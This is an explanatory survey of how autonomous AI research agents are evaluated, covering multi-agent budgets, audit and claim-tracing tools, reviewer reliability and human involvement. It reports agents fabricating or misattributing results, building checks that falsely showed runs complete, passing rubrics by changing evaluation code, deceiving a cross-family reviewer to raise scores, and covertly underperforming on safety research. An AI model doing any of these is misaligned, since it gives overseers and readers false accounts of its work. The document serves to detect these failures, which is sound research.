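When the token budget is fixed, coordination between agents leaves fewer tokens for reasoning. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 configurations with the same average number of reasoning tokens. Systems that combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents needed 44.3 turns, 6.2 times as many as a single agent. At 4,800 tokens per trial, they had about 110 tokens per turn, compared with about 670 for a single agent.

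*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer one agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that agents would write from C. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal reader of C would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

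Long research projects break two of the assumptions behind this argument. The full record may be too long for one agent to read or use well. Agents also collect new evidence. A subagent that reads fifty papers or runs an experiment can report something the orchestrator could not have worked out from its own files.

According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication between agents adds information only if they hold different evidence. In an extreme case, three agents each see a different random bit and must work out whether the number of ones is odd. They need all three bits to answer, because one or even two give no clue. If all the agents had read the same prompt, discussion could only help them make better use of the information they already had.

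Agents that search in parallel can be identical. Parallel search is useful when an evaluator can easily compare the results, the equipment can run several experiments at once, and agents can see what the others have tried. Its main benefit is speed, but this has limits. When Gao and colleagues gave AutoScientists four chips instead of one, the time per experiment fell from 9.7 to 4.4 minutes. This was a speed-up of 2.2 times rather than 4, because the agents' reasoning took as long as before. Three workers that share one chip, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment, get more attempts per round but don't finish their training runs any sooner.

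Agents are specialised only if they differ in a way that affects the work, such as having different data, tools or models, or being responsible for a task that the others would neglect. Giving copies of one model the titles "architect" and "optimizer expert" may only vary their prompts. The analysts in AutoScientists are a better example of specialisation, because they study the whole record while other agents run the experiments. On the drug-safety task, removing the analysts and giving their duties to the experiment agents lowered the score from 0.867 to 0.738, where 0.5 is chance. Three repeats of the full system scored between 0.830 and 0.867, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop.

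For a short task with one chip and a reliable score, a larger budget is probably better used to run a single agent for longer. Adding agents is more likely to be worthwhile when the project has too much material for one context window, or when separate experiments and sources can provide evidence that one agent would take too long to collect.

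## Checking claims against the experiments that were run

Most readers see only the manuscript, and an agent can describe an experiment it never ran as fluently as one it ran. In the digit-recognition project, a paper might report an average over ten random starts when the folder holds logs for only nine, or describe a new training method while the program still uses the old one. A reader could not detect either error from the text alone, but could find both by checking the logs and the code.

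*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Beel and colleagues tested an early system, The AI Scientist, in 2025 and found invented numerical results and experiments that did not support the manuscripts' conclusions. Larger studies from 2026 show that newer agents still make such errors, though some make far fewer than others.

### Follow-up papers on 15 open problems

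In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, nearly all from US Department of Energy national laboratories. An author of each paper proposed a direction that nobody had published, as far as they knew, and set the conditions a successful follow-up had to meet. A language model turned these into a task description and rubrics, to which the scientists made 112 edits. About half the tasks had no single score to improve. One such task was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, so the agent had to work out which experiment would answer the question.

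The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions in the rubrics. They could use the internet and had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the scaffold relaunched it until the agent judged its own submission complete, for up to five rounds. A grading agent based on GPT-6 Astra then read the papers, code and logs.

| Standard | What it requires | Papers that met it in full |
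|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The paper matches the recorded work | 21 of 135 |
| Completeness | All the required files and records exist | 1 of 135 |
| Sufficiency | The work meets the scientist's conditions for success | 0 of 135 |

The other 114 papers failed the integrity check, some for more than one reason. In 90, the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 described work that the agent had not done. Only three agents had papers that passed: GPT-6 Astra with 11 of its 15, GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4.

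A paper fails this strict standard if it misses a single condition. The grader applied about 18 integrity conditions to the average paper, so an agent that met each one 98 percent of the time, independently, would pass on about 70 percent of papers (0.98¹⁸), which is close to GPT-6 Astra's result. If a paper only had to meet 90 percent of the conditions, 13 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers would pass on integrity and 4 on sufficiency. The best agents are therefore closer to the scientists' standard than a score of zero would imply. But six of the nine agents had no paper that met even 90 percent of the integrity conditions.

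The researchers also read the traces of 64 runs to see what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent treated a limited check as proof that the whole task was complete, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then built a completion checker from the launch program's list instead of the plan, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started.

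In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and described the shortfall instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method did worse than the baseline, both when fitted to the full dataset and on all three additional materials. After trying many times to improve the method, it made these results the focus of its paper. Such a paper can be honest without giving the scientist what they wanted.

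Giving agents more time doesn't seem to improve their papers. GPT-6 Astra had the shortest typical run, with a median of 1.3 hours, and papers from an agent's longer runs were no better than those from its shorter ones.

### What a reviewer misses without the code

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares reviews of manuscripts alone with reviews that also drew on the project files. Three coding agents received short guidelines, then chose their own ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers. Each agent produced three papers in each of 13 fields of computer science, from operating systems to computer vision, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each.

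The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the outside judge in the ScientistTwo study, read only the manuscripts. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with read-only access to the code and logs, and looked up the references online. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files by hand. The first two rows of the table give average scores on a scale from 0 to 10, and the others give the share of papers with each fault.

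| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper contradicts the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or nonexistent references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claim | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

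Zhang and colleagues describe three failure modes: fabricated results (which cover the contradictions and false references in the table), underpowered experiments, and mismatches between the plan and its execution. Each agent had its own weaknesses. Codex planned about six experiments per project and often called its papers pilot studies. It had little evidence but mostly reported it accurately. Kimi Code planned about 13 experiments per project but couldn't carry them all out, and in some papers it reported results for baselines it had never run.

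When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers looked competitive with people's. They averaged 5.45, just above the 5.42 that the researchers calculated for a typical submission to the ICLR conference in 2025. When reviewers could also see the files, Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. The files may not explain the whole drop in scores, because the two kinds of review also used different models and instructions. The inspection by hand is better evidence. After it, the researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

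The Stanford reviewer was also a poor judge of papers written by people. It scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. This comparison favours the human reviewers because their scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted. But the Stanford reviewer would also have accepted 52 percent of the rejected papers, the same share as The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer.

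### One claim, from hypothesis to manuscript

To catch such errors, a checker needs to know what the agent meant to test as well as what it ran. In an example from *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), an agent plans to add a component to a model but replaces an existing one while writing the code. The score is genuine, but it comes from a different comparison than the one planned. The paper calls an unresolved mismatch of this kind "claim drift".

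The Agentic Scientist has safeguards against claim drift at several points. An invented claim about digit recognition shows how they work.

The ideation agent, which can't run experiments itself, writes the hypothesis: adding copies of the training images rotated by up to 10 degrees will raise accuracy on new images by at least half a percentage point. It also writes an ordered plan and a rubric:

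1. The program rotates only training images.
2. No rotation exceeds 10 degrees.
3. Nothing else about the training changes.
4. The old and new versions both run from the same five random starts.

Lange and colleagues call this bundle a contract, and they use the same word for the file that defines the whole task. Software rejects the bundle if any part is missing. The execution agent then writes new versions of the program, without overwriting earlier ones, and collects evidence for each item in the rubric.

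Suppose the execution agent also doubles the training time, and average accuracy rises from 93.0 to 94.1 percent. The system now makes two separate decisions:

| | Correct program with a higher score | No higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Every rubric item passes | Contract complete, new best program | Contract complete, old program stays |
| At least one item fails | Contract incomplete, new best program | Contract incomplete, old program stays |

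The longer training breaks the third rule, so the contract remains incomplete. The program still becomes the worker's best because it is correct and scores higher. Separating these decisions lets an agent complete a contract by fairly testing an idea that turns out not to work. It also saves useful programs that the agent reached by another route. However, the best program may now contain changes that no hypothesis covered.

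The search selects this program as the best. An ablation then removes the rotated images but keeps the longer training, and accuracy falls only from 94.1 to 93.9 percent. The writing agent nevertheless drafts the sentence "Rotation raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points." It must also produce a claim-to-source map, which links each claim in the manuscript to the file that supports it. Software checks that the links are in place, and this claim passes because 93.0 and 94.1 are both real results.

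An audit agent then checks the paper's numbers, comparisons and conclusions against the evidence. It should find the ablation and point out that rotation accounts for only 0.2 points. The auditor works on a read-only copy of the files, so it can't alter a result to suit the paper. It reports the problem to the writing agent, which corrects the sentence, and then all the checks run again.

How well a contract catches mistakes depends largely on its rubric, which an agent writes for itself. Without the rubric's third item, the contract would have counted as complete, and only the ablation would have exposed the mistake. The rubrics in the system's mathematics campaign had a similar gap, and programs that changed the evaluation method passed all of them. Contracts also did not reliably raise the scores of agent teams in Liu and colleagues' tests, but they record what the agent intended, which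 an auditor can compare with what it did.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

A link to a file is useful only if it points to the right file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers that Lee and colleagues had collected. Of these, 211 were results, and the rest were settings or numbers picked up by mistake. Fifty-three of the results had no proper support. Of those, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but only as the result of another experiment, model or measurement, and the other six did not appear at all. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, the researchers estimate that 81 percent of unsupported numbers appear in the files as the result of something else.

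Some agents reported a baseline's result as the new method's, or the result of one run as an average over several. According to one paper, a method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a timer reading, in seconds.

The researchers conclude that agents mostly misattribute real numbers rather than invent them. The 81 percent is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because large projects contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match something by chance. When the researchers slightly altered reported numbers to make them wrong, 88 percent still matched an entry in the agent's files. The timer may be one such coincidence. Cases where a baseline's result appears under the new method's name are more convincing.

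Searching the files for a reported number is therefore almost useless as a check. It accepted around nine in ten of the unsupported numbers. The researchers built a checker that also compares words. If C is the set of meaningful words around a number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the name and location of a stored result, the match between them scores

s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|),

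where |C ∩ E| counts the words they share and |C ∪ E| counts all the different words in both. The score has to reach 0.12. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched a stored value whose name contained the words "half chain entropy bits", with a score of 0.38. In another, a reported error of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best of these was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. As a guard against coincidence, the checker also tries up to ten slightly different numbers in place of the real one, and certifies the real number only if it scores higher than all of them.

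The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those (92 percent) had proper support. The tradeoff for this precision is that it certifies only about a third of supported numbers. Most of the numbers it doesn't certify are sound, so a missing certificate is a reason to check the number, not evidence of an error.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the closest matches from the files, recognised more of the supported numbers than the checker did (95 percent), but it also accepted more of the unsupported ones (19 of 53, compared with 7). In the part of the sample not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both the model and the checker accepted were supported. It makes sense to let the checker certify what it can and use a model to sort the rest for a person to review.

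Across 99 papers, the checker certified an average of 76 percent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17 percent for each of the other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 14 percent, although it had done well in the integrity check. The two results may differ because the integrity check has only two or three conditions per paper about tracing numbers, and these may cover only the headline results.

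### ScientistOne's chain of evidence

ScientistOne, a system from Google Cloud, records the source of each claim before it writes the paper. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, call this a chain of evidence and define what it requires for four kinds of claim:

- A citation must lead to a real publication whose content fits the way the paper describes it.
- A number must lead to a recorded output, such as a line in a log.
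- A description of a method must lead to code that implements it.
- A conclusion must follow from numbers and methods that have their own evidence.

The system first writes a plain account of the project and tags each factual claim with its source. Software checks that the sources exist and that the main score is right. A model then looks for exaggeration, contradictions and unfair comparisons, and the system rewrites or removes the claims that have these problems. The system writes the manuscript only after these checks. A claim verifier then checks the manuscript again, because a model can change a claim's meaning when it rewords it.

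Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other systems on five problems in computer systems, such as cutting the cost of sending data between cloud regions. All five systems used the same Gemini model, and each wrote three papers on each problem.

| System | Reported score matches a new run | Papers whose code breaks the task's rules | Nonexistent references | Method matches the code |
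|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, template-free version | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The first column leaves out one problem whose scores depend on the hardware. The AI Scientist's results on rules and methods are not a fair comparison, because its usual workflow did not suit these tasks. Its misreported scores are more informative. In four of the seven cases, the paper gave a better score from another stage of the project instead of the submitted program's score. One program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation. The writing model had received summaries from every stage and used the wrong one.

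AutoResearchClaw's writing agent saw a summary of the experiments but not the final program, so it made up names and descriptions for the algorithms. Only three of the system's 15 papers matched the code.

ScientistOne's own verifier missed the system's single mismatch between paper and code. The paper described a solver that used a language model to guide an evolutionary search, but the code followed a fixed routing procedure with no language model. The check on numbers matched 627 of 639 numbers to the log lines their tags pointed to, but it allows a difference of 5 percent, so it would accept an accuracy of 93 percent in the paper when the log records 91 percent.

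The results suggest that recording sources from the start prevents many errors. They don't show how much each safeguard contributes, because the systems differ in many other ways. The team also built ScientistOne to meet the same standard it used for the audit. Research with good records can still be weak. ScholarPeer, the automated reviewer that ScientistTwo later used, accepted 6 of the 15 papers and gave them an average of 2.3 out of 4 for soundness.

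### ARIS and a reviewer from another model family

ScientistOne used one model throughout, so the model that wrote a claim also helped to check it. ARIS, an open-source research scaffold, is designed to avoid this. In *ARIS*, Yang, Li and Li (2026) recommend having one model do the work and a model from a different family, usually another company's, review it.

The reviewer receives file paths and a question, not a summary. If the working model described its own experiment, the reviewer might judge the description instead of the files. Claims then pass through three checks:

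1. A reviewer inspects the evaluation code and results. It looks, for instance, for "correct" answers that a model generated itself, and for numbers that appear in no output file.
2. The system marks each claim as supported, partially supported or invalidated. A claim can't count as fully supported if its experiment failed the first check.
3. A reviewer with no memory of the project compares the manuscript with the raw files, and looks for mistakes such as reporting only the best random seed.

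The first check can't stop a run, but its warnings carry over into the later checks. Yang and colleagues added these checks because a conversation between the two models was not enough. They report that the working model would try to deceive the reviewer to raise its score quickly.

Yang and colleagues' evidence that the design of ARIS works is one overnight run. In about eight hours, ARIS ran more than 20 experiments, removed unsupported claims and raised its reviewer's score from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10. They state that this doesn't show that a reviewer from another model family is better than one from the same family. Showing that would require a comparison in which only the reviewer changes and people count the remaining errors.

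### How reliable the checkers are

Most of these safeguards rely on a model to decide whether a piece of work meets a written condition. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on this task. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each with an agent's output, one condition and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. Two groups of people independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4 percent of them. The researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

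The scores below are balanced accuracy, so guessing would score 50.

| | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,615 | 843 |
| Average length in tokens | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Best model | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 94.7 | GPT-5.4, 89.4 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models did about as well as the individual human labellers, and newer models may do better. The coding runs are closer to what an auditor of research has to read, because the evidence is spread over many commands, failed attempts and repairs. Some models did well on reports but much worse on coding runs. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, scored 89.3 on reports and 70.8 on coding runs.

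Even a small error rate matters when a paper has to meet every condition. If a judge recognises 89 percent of the conditions that a paper meets, and its errors are independent, a flawless paper with 18 conditions would pass only about 12 percent of the time (0.89¹⁸). Peng and colleagues find that a majority vote over several attempts helps, with diminishing returns.

The judge in Lee and colleagues' study combined four attempts and passed 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers on every integrity condition, so it can't be making errors of this kind that often. It may be more accurate than the models in RuVerBench, or more lenient. It also graded papers written by the model it runs on, and that model ranked first.

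Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and rubrics. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra, the original judge, had passed 6, and the two agreed on 22 of the 30. The pass rate clearly depends on the judge, and GPT-6 Astra seems to be the stricter one. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, so favouritism is unlikely to explain those agents' lead, although 30 papers are too few to settle the ranking.

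How often the judge agrees with experts depends on what they are judging. Lee and colleagues gave each original paper's author three anonymous follow-ups to assess. The judge matched all 41 of the experts' comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. The rubrics covered 94 percent of the major weaknesses the experts listed, and the judge agreed with the expert on 83 percent of those. For criticisms of scientific quality and impact, the figures fell to 75 and 64 percent. One expert complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it had motivated the new method, but the judge had rated the same discussion as substantial because it named many related methods.

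The perfect agreement on goals doesn't show whether the judge would recognise a successful paper, because the judge found that every paper fell short.

### Four questions about a result

A paper can pass one kind of check and fail another, so it helps to separate what each can establish.

| Question | Where the answer lies | What can still go wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Was it run? | Logs and output files | The experiment had a faulty design |
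| Was it run correctly? | Code, data and a repeated run | The result supports a narrower claim than the paper makes |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Baselines, ablations and the full list of attempts | Someone has already published it |
| Is it new? | Earlier publications, and experts in the field | The result may be new but unimportant |

Software can do much of the checking for the first question if the agent saved its outputs and could not edit them later. The checks on numbers in ScientistOne and in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study are examples. Rerunning a submitted program also tests whether its score is reproducible.

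To check whether an agent ran an experiment correctly, someone has to compare the code with the plan and judge whether the plan was sound. Getting the same score on every run isn't enough, because a program that trains on its test images can do that too. Poor work can also leave orderly records. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

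A conclusion can be misleading even when all its numbers are correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Owen in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely mentioned the selection. Without that selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. A reader could trace every number in such a paper to a real run, but would need a record of the other runs to find the problem.

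A project's own files cannot establish that a result is new, as the dispute over the A-Lab's compounds showed. Of the 24 working systems Ding and colleagues examined, only 38 percent reported any method for checking novelty. Lee and colleagues asked scientists for research directions they believed nobody had published, but 63 of the 135 papers still fell short of the rubrics' requirements on literature and originality.

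## Where people act in systems called autonomous

The agents that wrote follow-up papers for Lee and colleagues worked without help once they started, but scientists had already chosen the research directions, supplied code and data, and set the conditions for success. Other systems that their developers call autonomous also depend on people at some point, and the finished paper often doesn't show this.

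### Eight human entry points

A human entry point is any place where a person supplies, chooses, approves, carries out or corrects part of the work. The table lists eight, roughly in the order a project reaches them.

| Entry point | Example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Researchers picked the learning rule that The Agentic Scientist extended |
| Supplying code or data | The first version of The AI Scientist started from a person's working program |
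| Writing the evaluator | Researchers prepared The Agentic Scientist's five main tasks by hand |
| Approving steps | BioAgents can pause until a researcher accepts its plan |
| Doing laboratory work | People grew the cells and ran the tests for Robin |
| Selecting among outputs | People picked three of The AI Scientist's manuscripts for a workshop |
| Correcting text | Researchers weakened a claim in a paper drafted by The Agentic Scientist |
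| Deciding to publish | Sakana AI withdrew a workshop paper that would probably have been accepted |

The decisions people make early affect everything that follows. Whoever writes the evaluator for the digit-recognition project decides that accuracy counts and training time doesn't, and a hundred later experiments depend on that decision. Selection comes late, but it is harder to detect than editing because it leaves the manuscript unchanged.

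*Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 research systems by the main way they take human feedback. In seven, including Kosmos and the template-free version of The AI Scientist, a person sets the question and judges the finished output. Four, such as Co-Scientist and Agent Laboratory, take feedback between phases. Another four let a person shape the research plan, and the last four let a person interrupt or redirect the work while it is under way.

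Approving steps is useful only if the system pauses at the right moments. In BioAgents' semi-autonomous mode, an agent decides after each cycle whether to pause. According to Weidener and colleagues, it should pause when, for example, results contradict each other, the same evidence supports rival conclusions, or the next steps lead in incompatible directions. In autonomous mode, the system can run for 20 cycles by default without a checkpoint.

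An agent may not recognise when it needs help. Emami and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, ten research tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. Even when encouraged to use the tool, the agent asked only one question across all ten tasks. When required to ask a question before every action, it asked 92 and scored 0.24, compared with 0.39 without the tool. The only reply it received was an automatic message to continue, so the experiment can't show whether real advice would have helped.

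### The workshop test

In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts written by the template-free version of The AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop on the limitations of deep learning, which welcomed negative results. The organisers had consented, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system but not which ones. Nobody edited the manuscripts. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but Sakana AI withdrew it, as it had planned to do regardless of the outcome. The other two papers fell short of acceptance.

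The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. At that rate, about two of three typical submissions would be accepted, so one in three is slightly below average, though with so few papers the difference may be chance. Lu and colleagues reviewed the papers themselves and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

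Before submitting, people had filtered the system's output at every stage. Lu and colleagues give the counts in their supplement, and in each case people kept one item:

| Final paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | 25 (shared pool) | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The three submissions came from 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups. People first looked for ideas that suited the workshop and that current models could carry out. They then discarded experiments whose code produced errors or whose design didn't match the hypothesis. Finally, they checked the drafts for broken citations, missing or duplicated figures and excess length. For the paper on pest detection, they also picked real-world datasets and changed the prompt to favour fields such as agriculture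 and public health.

Software could do most of the final check, but deciding whether an experiment tests its hypothesis takes scientific judgement, and the system often fails here.

Lu and colleagues reply that without filtering, the system would still have produced the same papers, along with many others, at a greater total cost. This is a good answer to a question about authorship, because picking a manuscript is different from writing it, and the system wrote these three from title to references.

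The reply doesn't establish how often an unattended run would succeed. If every idea had led to as many experiments and write-ups as the chosen ones did, the pest-detection pool alone would have produced 136 × 16 × 6 = 13,056 manuscripts. The other pool would have added between 25 × 6 × 7 = 1,050 and 25 × 8 × 24 = 4,800, depending on which of its two papers was typical. Someone would still have had to find the three submissions among roughly 14,000 to 18,000 manuscripts.

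The success rate can't be calculated from the counts either. People needed only one write-up from each group, so some of the 23 they passed over for the first paper may have been just as good. A fair estimate would require reviewing a random sample of unfiltered manuscripts.

An automated filter might eventually do this job. With its usual instructions, the Automated Reviewer rated all three papers below conference standard. After the team adjusted its prompt for a workshop, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers had also scored highly enough. This result is encouraging, but it is one success on three papers that people had already screened.

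Lu and colleagues compare their test of the AI Scientist with two similar ones. People wrote the related-work sections of the papers by Carl, a system from AutoScience AI, and edited several other sections. For Zochi, a system from Intology AI, people steered the experiments and made the figures. The AI Scientist needed less help of this kind, so Lu and colleagues describe it as more fully automated. Their comparison covers human work on the papers themselves but not selection.

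### What people changed in the ALIFE paper

Sakana AI presented its next accepted paper as the work of human researchers who used The Agentic Scientist as a tool. *Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) studies Error Diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation. Backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards through a network to calculate how much each connection contributed to an error, and there is little evidence that brains do this. Error Diffusion sends the error at the output directly to every layer. ALIFE, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk in 2026 after reviewers gave it one strong accept, one weak accept and one weak reject.

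Lange and colleagues report that people chose the research direction, the starting method, the benchmarks and the first rubrics. One rubric prohibited any hidden use of backpropagation, because the system could otherwise have raised its score by abandoning the idea under study. Within these limits, a development version of The Agentic Scientist proposed methods, wrote the programs, ran the experiments and examined the failures.

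Its main contribution was to extend Error Diffusion from two possible answers to many. If there are C possible answers, hidden unit i learns only from the error on answer

r(i) = i mod C,

the remainder when i is divided by C. With ten digits, units 3, 13 and 23 all learn from the error on the digit 3. The system also found three changes that made training more stable. With them, accuracy rose from 50.4 to 96.7 percent on handwritten digits and from 11.6 to 61.7 percent on a harder collection of small photographs.

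People then moved the method to a new domain, reinforcement learning, with tasks such as controlling a simulated robot and playing a game. They transferred the best program, prepared the simulated environments and required the method to keep the standard training objective. The Agentic Scientist adapted the method within that constraint.

Before submission, people checked that the programs matched the hypotheses, that the tables and figures came from the right code, and that every reference existed and supported the sentence that cited it. They added statistical tests, removed several citations, and added some that the system had missed, including the original work on Error Diffusion, which survives only on an archived web page. They also changed the draft's claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" backpropagation to "performs on par with" where the results were comparable.

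Lange and colleagues counted the words that changed in each revision, with percentages of the manuscript's length beforehand:

| Revision | Inserted | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| From the system's draft to the submission | 664 (17.5%) | 405 (10.7%) |
| From the submission to the final version, after peer review | 1,329 (32.8%) | 630 (15.6%) |

These counts understate what people contributed. The change to "performs on par with" accounts for six of the 1,069 words in the first row, but it withdraws the claim that the new method beats the standard one. Checking a reference and finding it correct adds nothing to the count. The count also omits the move to reinforcement learning, because that happened before the system wrote the draft. Counts can also overstate a contribution, since some later changes only clarified notation and terms that had confused the reviewers.

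Emami and colleagues propose a similar measure, the edit distance between an agent's draft and a person's final version, as an easily computed indicator of how much effort collaboration takes. The three workshop manuscripts would score zero on it, although people had passed over 158 ideas in the process that led to them.

The people who checked the work also missed at least one problem. The final paper gives the new method's score in Craftax, an exploration game, as 20.9 in one place and 23.0 in another. The higher score seems to belong to a variant without the paper's biological constraint. It may be left over from before the final revision, which added results for the constrained version.

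The paper's acknowledgement states that AI helped generate ideas, run experiments and refine hypotheses, but it doesn't name The Agentic Scientist or explain how the work was divided. Lange and colleagues explain the division in their account.

### When the agent chooses the question

People set the topic for both of Sakana AI's accepted papers. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, October 2026), the agent chose the specific question, and its instructions suggested only a broad area, societal problems that can be studied with open data. Fujimura reported every run in the evaluation.

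The human dealt only with a managing agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5. This agent started the research agent, restarted it with fixed messages after interruptions and passed on a review, but gave no research advice. The research agent, which used GPT-6.1 Sol, worked as follows:

1. It listed at least six technologies that had first become possible around 2024 or later.
2. It looked for fields outside computer science where each technology might remove an obstacle, and wrote at least twelve candidate questions.
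3. It revised or discarded candidates that failed its checks, for example because the answer followed from definitions or because no public data could confirm it.
4. It sent its top five to a critic, GPT-6 Astra, and then made its own choice.
5. It ran the study and wrote a paper. A reviewer based on Claude Opus 5.5 then reran the analysis from the files, and the research agent had two hours to respond.

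All five runs produced a finished paper, with 6.5 to 11.7 hours of work before the first draft. The human set up an access key and opened a terminal. After the initial instructions, the research agent received 14 restart messages and five reviews from the managing agent. The questions it chose included whether satellite data can reveal a year's change in tree cover, and how to choose training examples so that a map doesn't miss small wetlands.

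The reviewer reproduced the numbers in every draft, and its main criticisms were about interpretation. In one study, scrambled satellite data had as large an effect as the real data, but the abstract still presented the effect as a finding. After the review, the agent wrote that the paper had not established such an effect. People had made a similar correction to the ALIFE paper, so another model can at least sometimes do this part of their work.

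Two outside AI reviewers then read the finished papers. Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 5.4 out of 10 and rated all five at workshop level. Muse Wonder gave them an average of 4.1, with only three of its ten reviews rating a paper clearly at workshop level and the other seven rating it borderline. Both gave low marks for generality and clarity, and neither clearly recommended any paper for a leading conference. No person has reviewed the papers, so these scores aren't comparable with the 6.33 from the ICLR workshop.

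Reporting every run gives a completion rate, which the workshop test could not provide. Five successes are still a small sample, since a system that finished only 55 percent of its runs would finish five in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵). Fujimura originally planned to exclude a pilot run and count the next five. After seeing three results, he counted the pilot and dropped the last planned run. The paper discloses this change.

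Humans still influenced the research through the instructions, which Fujimura had revised over 13 development runs. While the instructions specified computer science as the field, 11 of 15 candidate questions in one run were about computer systems. In the next run, seven of 15 were about compression, storage or caching, apparently because the instructions limited the resources the run itself could use. When a new version removed the field and suggested societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates from the same model were about society. The shift was large, but other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

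The agent's choices were narrow even within the broad area. Four of the five final studies used the same kind of satellite data, because few recent technologies have both public outputs and public records to check those outputs against.

### A stored model of one researcher's taste

A researcher's judgement can also influence a project while the researcher is absent. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes kkanbu, a stored network of one researcher's views on what makes an experiment worth doing, built partly from interviews. Agents consulted it when choosing search terms, proposing an experiment, deciding what to examine in the results and picking the next direction.

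The project trained controllers for a simulated four-legged robot that has to cross a room full of obstacles. Two thirds of the score came from rooms more crowded than those used in training. The team ran the same loop with and without kkanbu on eleven lines of research. In both versions, agents had to record a prediction before each experiment, along with the result that would refute it.

| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
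|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Hypotheses refuted, among completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best score of a trained controller | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Experiments that adapted the robot's behaviour after training | 5 | 0 |

The version without kkanbu produced the best trained controller. Its agents noticed that the expert demonstrations used for training contained no sideways step in about 8.65 million frames. New demonstrations with sidestepping and braking led to the score of 91.0. But agents on about seven lines of research had separately reached this diagnosis before any acted on it, because they couldn't see the failures on other lines. With kkanbu, a lesson from one line reached another within a day.

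Kkanbu also proposed a filter that slows or redirects the robot when it is about to hit something. Adding the filter to a finished controller raised its score from 87.5 to 92.4, the highest in the project. The 92.4 is probably a little too high, because the team picked the best of five settings using the same test conditions that produced the score.

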